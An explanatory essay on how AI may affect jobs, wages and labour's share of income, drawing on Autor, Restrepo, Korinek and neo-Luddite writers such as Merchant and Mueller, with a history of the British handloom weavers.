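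New work also pays similar people more than existing work does. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, attribute this to expertise that few people have yet acquired, and think it helps explain why the labour share held up for so long. The MIT Stone Center's summary of the research reports that 18% of American workers between 2011 and 2023 held jobs introduced since 1970. The extra pay fades as more people learn the skills, so an economy needs a steady flow of new work to maintain it. People under 30 and people in cities benefit most, according to MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers*. Public spending can also help. Building factories during the Second World War seems to have moved local workers into new and better-paid occupations.

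### Which part of the job the machine takes

Computers automated much of the work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, with opposite results. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, give these figures for the United States, with pay adjusted for inflation:

| | Employed, 1980 | Employed, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
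| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Software took over accounting clerks' simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and left them with problems that need training. Fewer people could do the job, and those who could earned more. Inventory clerks' work was deskilled, meaning it was reorganised so that less skilled, cheaper workers could do it. They lost the harder tasks, such as calculating prices, and kept the counting and stacking. Almost anyone could now do the job, so more people entered, pay fell, and employment nearly tripled.

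To test whether the pattern was general, Autor and Thompson compared official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and followed pay and employment in 303 occupations. They scored a task as expert if its description used rare words that belong to a particular field. Wages rose and employment fell, relative to other occupations, where the remaining tasks demanded more expertise. The reverse happened where they demanded less. The number of tasks had a separate effect, as occupations that lost more tasks than they gained tended to shrink. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because clerks became more productive and fewer were needed to meet the demand for accounts.

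The theory predicts that senior software engineers will gain from AI, because it writes the routine code and leaves them the design work. Junior engineers should see lower pay but possibly more jobs, because writing code was their main expertise and people without it can now enter the field. So far, the payroll records described earlier do not fit the prediction about jobs, since they show employers hiring fewer young people into occupations exposed to AI. People without coding expertise may take longer to enter, or AI may be doing the junior tasks outright instead of making them easier.

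### Labour's share in 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, American workers' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned from producing the country's output. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Another official measure, which covers businesses outside farming, was 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since it began in 1947. The two levels are not comparable, but both measures are at or near record lows.

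Most of the decline came before ChatGPT, which makes it hard to blame on AI. On the business measure, labour's share was 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). By the 2010s it was mostly between 54% and 57%. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the fall to 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026).

AI may have contributed to the recent fall in labour's share, but other causes may have too. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, points to a marked weakening of workers' bargaining position over the past five years. Corporate profits rose 9% in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Some profits may come from selling AI, which would lower labour's share even if the AI displaced nobody. A larger fall in the industries that had automated most would be evidence of displacement,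 but a national total cannot show that.

Hourly pay can rise while labour's share of income falls. When the share falls from 63.9% to 52.8%, hourly pay rises if output per hour grows by more than 21%.

### If AI can do the new tasks too

The reinstatement effect depends on people doing the new tasks better than machines. If AI could do each new task as soon as it appeared, new tasks would no longer raise the labour share.

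In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) examines an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all valuable work with enough computing power. Nobody would pay a person more than the cost of the computing that could replace them. In the simplest version, total output is A × (Q + H), where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to reproduce all human work, and A is the output per unit of computing power. Workers receive A × H, so their share is H ÷ (Q + H). If H and Q are both 100, workers receive half of all income. If Q grows to 9,900, they receive 1%, although their wages have not changed.

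Some work, such as hospitality or live performance, might never be worth automating. Wages for that work would still have a ceiling, because people would automate it if wages rose high enough.

Restrepo nevertheless concludes that average wages would be higher than before AGI. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive economy they would have to earn at least as much outside it. This argument applies only to the average, and a worker whose last remaining task became automatable could take a sudden pay cut. It also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, but workers in the zone would need land and energy, and the AI economy would be bidding for both.

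Korinek is more pessimistic, largely because of those other resources. He expects wages to fall faster than the price of energy, on which food production depends heavily. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of energy and even land, and that if it did not, the total of wages and income from such resources would still rise. That total could rise while wages fall, so a worker who owns no land could still be worse off.

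In one simulation that Korinek presents, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks and then collapse, though he stresses that the threshold depends on the assumptions. Such a path is compatible with Restrepo's result, which allows wages to fall from a peak as long as they stay above their pre-AGI level. But on such a path, rising pay during the early years of AI would be poor evidence about what comes later. Pay in the surviving jobs could also mislead, since Edhan and Hellman (2026) show in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* that such pay can rise while the number of jobs and total labour income shrink.

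Korinek denies that any economic law guarantees workers a valuable role. In Sablik's interview *Anton Korinek* (2025), he said economists had spent 200 years fighting the lump-of-labour fallacy, which made it hard for them to change course if technological unemployment became a real concern for other reasons. He still expects some work to remain. Korinek's *Transformative AI* (2026) lists temporary barriers to automation, such as regulation and customers' trust in people, and more lasting reasons to want a human, as in sport, religion and the oversight of AI. It is doubtful that such work could support most people. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* points out that a few star entertainers could keep the labour share above zero while everyone else's wages shrank as a share of income. Restrepo and Korinek both have ties to the AI company Anthropic, Restrepo through its Economic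 Advisory Council and Korinek through the Anthropic Institute.

Autor and Thompson give more weight to new human work. They reject what they call the "lump of expertise fallacy", the belief that the amount of new expertise to master is limited. People in 1900 could not have imagined most of today's occupations, and Autor and Thompson think we may be no better at imagining future ones. Important inventions also do more than copy existing work. Aircraft, for example, created the need for aircraft crews. Someone will have to decide which problems AI should solve and apply its answers to particular cases.

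These are good reasons to expect new tasks, but weaker reasons to expect people to do them. Even if expertise is unlimited, AI could still acquire it first. Autor and Thompson themselves explain that earlier computers needed explicit instructions, which protected work that people do by judgement and cannot fully explain, whereas modern AI learns such work from examples. They also note that teams of people and computers beat either alone at chess, but only for a short time.

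They therefore take seriously a future in which labour is no longer scarce and most people have nothing to sell. They are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will have jobs much like today's, and less certain about 2040 and 2050. They also warn that if labour's share of income falls steeply in the next decade or two, democracies could fail well before AI can do everything.

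## The neo-Luddite answer on control and distribution

Suppose a firm gives its ten translators software that produces a first draft. All ten keep their jobs, but they now correct drafts instead of translating, at a lower rate per page and to tighter deadlines. An economist looking for technological unemployment will find none, yet every translator is worse off.

Neo-Luddites say that the original Luddites were fighting changes of this kind. Of the four claims called the Luddite fallacy, they defend the ones about pay and control. Some neo-Luddites also predict mass job loss, but the argument about control doesn't support that forecast. It shows that jobs could get worse while employment holds steady, but not that they are getting worse.

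The best-known version comes from Brian Merchant, an American technology journalist who wrote *Blood in the Machine*, a sympathetic history of the Luddites. In Current Affairs' *Why You Should Be a Luddite*, he defines Luddism as "questioning who machinery serves" and quotes the Luddites' own phrase for what they opposed, machinery "hurtful to commonality". The Luddites worked with machines every day and often modified them. In his account, they objected when an owner used one to cut pay, replace trained workers with children, or move people from their homes into a factory under an overseer. He also thinks it is misleading to say that robots are coming for people's jobs, because managers decide whom to replace.

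### Where neo-Luddites differ

Merchant wants workers to have a democratic say in how employers introduce technology, and he thinks the practical first step is for more of them to join unions. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, he speaks well of the American car factories of 60 or 70 years ago, where assembly lines became more automated but workers could buy houses and had good pensions.

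Gavin Mueller, a media scholar who wrote *Breaking Things at Work*, distrusts that bargain. In Computer Weekly's *AI interview*, he says that twentieth-century unions accepted new technology in return for pay that rose with productivity. The gains were uneven and short-lived, and the new ways of working weakened the unions that had agreed to them. In *Decelerate Now* (2020), he therefore argues for slowing technological change, partly to give workers time to organise. He values autonomy at work for its own sake, even when it makes work somewhat less efficient. He welcomes reforms such as robot taxes but believes that only struggle can end capitalism.

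Jathan Sadowski, a social scientist at Monash University, gives public institutions a larger role. In *I'm a Luddite. You should be one, too*, published in Monash Lens, he calls for democratic control of technology, antitrust action against the largest technology companies, and public management of data as a collective good.

None of the three rejects technology as such, unlike Kirkpatrick Sale, an earlier neo-Luddite. In a review of Merchant's book, Dave Karpf recalls Sale insisting in 1995 that humanity was doomed unless it learned to live simply. Merchant and Mueller would probably disagree, though, about a machine that raised everyone's pay while giving managers tighter control. Merchant might accept it if the workers had agreed to it, while Mueller would worry that it would weaken the workers in the next dispute.

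### How a job can get worse without disappearing

Merchant has collected accounts from hundreds of workers affected by AI. Translators told him that their work had turned into checking AI output, which gives managers a reason to pay less because checking supposedly takes less skill. Such deskilling also lowered the pay of inventory clerks. But Autor and Thompson's theory also allows the opposite result, because finding subtle errors may take more expertise than translating routine text. Pay then depends partly on who decides what the remaining work is worth. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly because they expected studios to generate scripts with AI and pay writers less to rewrite them. Merchant asked for stories from people whom AI had harmed, so his accounts show that such things happen but not how often.

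Employers can also use AI as a threat. Suppose a worker produces 100 a day for a firm and could earn 40 elsewhere, and the firm has nobody else to do the work. If they split the gain from their agreement equally, the wage is 70, which leaves each of them 30 better off than without a deal. The firm then buys software that could earn it 30 a day without him. The software is much worse than he is, so the firm keeps him on. But the gain from agreement is now only 30 (100 − 40 − 30), and an equal split gives him 55. His pay has fallen by 15 although the software does none of his work. A bluff would have the same effect if he believed it. The threat is weaker when jobs are plentiful, because a worker with another offer at 70 would not accept 55.

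In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) argue that cheaper monitoring can also lower pay. Both are economists at the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank that favours stronger unions. They point out that a firm can get people to work hard either by paying them enough that they want to keep the job or by watching them closely. Trucking companies first fitted "black boxes" to their lorries to check that drivers took the required rest. The companies now use the devices to avoid paying drivers for time when the cargo is not moving. The same devices could support a driver's claim for a day's pay by proving that the driver had spent all day queuing at a port.

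A worse product can also take a skilled worker's market if it is cheap enough. The traditional stocking frame knitted a stocking in one piece. Less skilled workers could use the wide frame to make pieces of cloth, then stitch them together. This was faster, but the seams soon came apart. Merchant finds something similar among illustrators, who report losing the most work in pictures for internal presentations, where an image 60 or 70% as good will do. The complaint about stockings is stronger, because a company that uses a mediocre picture knows what it is getting, while someone buying stockings may not discover the bad seam until it splits. Meanwhile, the makers of good stockings lose sales.

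### What the Luddites wanted and what neo-Luddites want

Cloth workers petitioned Parliament for years before the machine-breaking began. They asked for a minimum wage and for pay in money instead of goods. They wanted the government to enforce laws that required a seven-year apprenticeship and set standards for the quality of cloth. Some proposed a tax on machine-made cloth, with part of the revenue going to support workers. According to Karpf, weavers also wanted a share of the profits from the new machines. Parliament rejected their proposals and repealed the old regulations.

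The Luddites' attacks were selective. They sent warning letters, and many owners avoided a raid by removing the machines and restoring the old rates of pay. According to Sadowski, the Luddites sometimes broke one owner's machines and spared another's in the same factory. Workers even favoured one new device that employers did not want, which counted the threads in a piece of cloth and could have proved the cloth's quality.

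Today's demands are more varied. Merchant's main example is the PEN Guild, a journalists' union at Politico, whose contract requires management to give notice of any AI that would seriously affect members' work and to discuss it with them. The screenwriters fought to stop studios from using AI to write scripts, and Merchant counts the result as a victory. He also likes the idea of ride-hailing apps owned by their drivers. Mueller cites South Korea's cut in tax incentives for robots and a French law that protects bookshops from Amazon by banning free delivery of discounted books.

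### The handloom weavers

The British cotton industry in the early nineteenth century is a good test of whether employment can grow while work gets worse. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, give these figures:

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Total employed | 274,000 | 366,000 |
| Handloom weavers' weekly pay | 240 pence | 99 pence |
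| Factory workers' weekly pay | 121 pence | 124 pence |
| Average weekly pay | 200 pence | 108 pence |

The paper's text gives the 1820 total as 336,000, but the two groups add up to 366,000, which also fits the paper's figure for average pay.

Employment rose by a third while average pay fell by nearly half, so the industry's weekly wage bill fell by about 28%, from roughly £229,000 to £164,000. The weavers' hourly pay probably fell further than their weekly pay, because they seem to have worked longer as rates dropped. Workers elsewhere did not gain enough to make up for this. Britain had no mass unemployment, but real wages across the economy barely rose before the 1820s.

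Weavers who moved into factories also lost control over their time. The historian E. P. Thompson described families who worked together at home, talked or sang at the loom, and ate when they chose. By 1820 handloom weavers earned a fifth less than factory workers, yet hundreds of thousands of them stayed at their looms. Most had little choice, since factories had only 11,000 weaving jobs in 1820 and owners preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Staying may also be a sign of how much weavers valued independence, as some historians believe.

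Machines explain less of the fall in pay than the story suggests. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. By the mid-1820s a power loom could do the work of up to seven and a half handlooms. Even at that rate, which earlier looms did not reach, the power looms of 1813 would have done the work of only 18,000 weavers, at a time when there were 212,000. The same generous calculation gives the work of 106,000 weavers for 1820, so competition from machines may have been serious by then. But much of the fall came earlier. In the 1780s and 1790s weavers could earn as much as 40 shillings (480 pence) a week, twice the average for 1806, when hardly anyone wove cotton by power. Near Colne in Lancashire, a weaving family's earnings fell from 52 shillings a week in 1814 to 27 in 1816, which looks more like the effect of a slump in trade than of the gradual spread of power looms.

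Easy entry probably mattered more at first. Weaving was quick to learn, and the number of handloom weavers almost doubled between 1788 and 1813. Many of the newcomers were spinners who had lost their work to spinning machines, so machinery contributed indirectly. Acemoglu and Johnson mention the easy entry but attribute the collapse mainly to the power loom. The historian E. H. Hunt, whom they cite, dates the decisive effect of mechanised weaving to after 1820. Britain had at least 100,000 power looms by 1833, and by 1862 only 3,000 handloom weavers were left.

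The weavers' case therefore shows clearly that an industry can employ more people at much lower wages, but it is weaker evidence that a new machine caused the fall in wages, at least before about 1815.

### New tasks and bargaining power

Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that workers share in the gains from automation only under two conditions. Demand for labour has to grow elsewhere, most reliably through new tasks, as in the task model, and workers need enough power to claim a share. The spinning machines met the first condition, because cheap yarn created a boom in weaving. The power loom did not, since machines already did most of the spinning and no other industry was growing fast enough to take the weavers. After about 1850, railways and engineering created new kinds of work, while unions gained the power to bargain and more men gained the vote. Because these changes happened at the same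 time, the history cannot show how much each contributed.

The weavers' good years also show that workers can have bargaining power without unions or votes. Weavers had no say in Parliament in the 1790s, but they had bargaining power because yarn was plentiful and people to weave it were scarce. They lost that power as more people took up the trade.

The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group at the Brookings Institution, cites anecdotal evidence that AI developers are putting more effort into automating tasks than into building tools that make workers more valuable.

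Bivens and Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute focus almost entirely on bargaining power. They argue that weaker unions, an eroded minimum wage and long periods of high unemployment have held down American pay since 1979. They think technology mainly affects how fast the economy grows, while policy determines who benefits. In the late 1990s, they point out, the internet spread and productivity accelerated, but low unemployment brought most workers healthy raises. They also note that the employment rate of Americans with only a high-school education has dropped sharply since 2000, while other rich countries with similar technology have avoided such a fall. These comparisons make it hard to blame technology alone, but they do not isolate the effect of unions or minimum wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo, who measured robot use directly, found that robots did lower wages.

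The institute's argument supports neo-Luddites on their central point, that the effect of a machine depends on who controls its use. Like Merchant, Bivens and Zipperer favour AI clauses in union contracts. But their argument gives workers little reason to resist technology itself. If productivity growth raises what workers could earn, then slowing it, as Mueller proposes, gives up some of the gains they might have bargained for.

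Bivens and Zipperer are also sceptical of laws aimed specifically at AI. In the mid-2010s, some employers used software that rejected applicants who had been out of work for more than six months. A ban would have helped some of those applicants at the expense of other unemployed people, because there were too few jobs. Celine McNicholas of the Economic Policy Institute warns that focusing too much on how employers use AI would suit exploitative employers, because it would distract from restoring workers' power.

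This view is weakest where technology changes the balance of power. A strike puts pressure on an employer who cannot do without the strikers, so software that does part of their work reduces that pressure. Bivens and Zipperer imagine that the Teamsters, the lorry drivers' union, could have kept the black box out in the 1950s. Driverless lorries would be much harder to resist. The institute's economists said in a webinar in May 2026 that their alarm about AI was "pretty low", but that if it did devalue labour on an unprecedented scale, "ownership has to be redistributed" (Economic Policy Institute, 2026).

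The evidence here that unions change the results of automation is mostly examples. The PEN Guild's contract shows that workers can win a right to notice, but not whether their pay and jobs then fared better than those at similar workplaces without that right. American statistics offer little help with that comparison. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, explains that federal surveys often ask firms only yes-or-no questions about AI and do not connect the answers to what happened to their workers. The right to notice was also hard to enforce. According to Merchant, management violated the clause and the dispute went to the National Labor Relations Board. Consultation alone may achieve little. Data & Society's *Last Place in the AI-First Economy* (2026) expresses doubt about including workers' views in technology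 design without any assurances.

### Objections

Machines make goods cheaper, which benefits everyone who buys those goods. In *Introduction: You Are a Luddite*, even the novelist Cory Doctorow, a Luddite sympathiser, describes handwoven cloth as a luxury and calls the much lower prices that followed mechanisation good news. Jon Bateman, who interviewed Merchant for Carnegie, loves his neighbourhood's co-operative grocery, which treats its staff well, but increasingly shops at cheaper supermarkets. Merchant welcomes AI where it serves people who would never have hired anyone, such as a tourist reading a menu in Japan, but admits he has no complete answer for cases where it competes with existing workers.

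The tax on machine-made cloth was a better proposal. If a machine cuts the cost of a yard of cloth from 10 pence to 6 and the tax is 1 penny, the price falls to 7. Buyers keep three-quarters of the saving, and the rest can support the weavers. But the tax does nothing about control over work, and it would be hard to apply to AI, whose contribution to a product is harder to measure than a length of cloth.

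Protecting people who already have a trade can also keep others out. Mueller himself says the Luddites were fighting partly over "who was allowed to do the work". A strictly enforced seven-year apprenticeship might have kept up weavers' pay, but it would have shut out many of the spinners who turned to weaving when they lost their own work. This is a strong objection to restrictions on entry. It is weaker against a minimum wage, which protects whoever does the job (although one set too high could reduce the number of jobs), and it hardly applies to a right to notice.

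Production may also move to countries with fewer restrictions, much as Ricardo warned that capital would go abroad. Merchant replies that the Luddites' Britain had no rival racing to industrialise first, and he thinks the AI industry invokes China mostly to avoid regulation. Even if he is right on both points, jobs could still move abroad. Cotton made up 42% of British exports by value in the mid-1810s, so a tax that also fell on exported cloth could have put many weavers out of work. Governments can reduce the problem by taxing goods where people buy them, as a value-added tax does. Some work, such as driving or warehouse packing, also has to happen near the customer. A country that slowed technology in general would be much more exposed to foreign competition.

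Finally, wages did rise. Historians broadly agree that British real wages grew steadily from the mid- or late 1830s, but their estimates of the increase between 1815 and 1851 range from 21% to 51%, mainly because they use different price indices. Neo-Luddites can reply that this was too late for many of the workers who had been harmed, and that the gains did not come from machinery alone. A weaver who was 20 in 1806 was about 50 when the steady rise began. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers* lists some of the reforms from the period, including seats in Parliament for industrial cities in 1832, enforceable limits on child labour in 1833, and the repeal in the 1840s of the Corn Laws, which had kept food expensive. Still, higher productivity made much of the later rise in living standards possible. That is a serious problem for Mueller's case for slowing technology down. It is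 less of a problem for Merchant, who would have put the machines in workshops controlled by workers, though he concedes that those workshops might have produced less.
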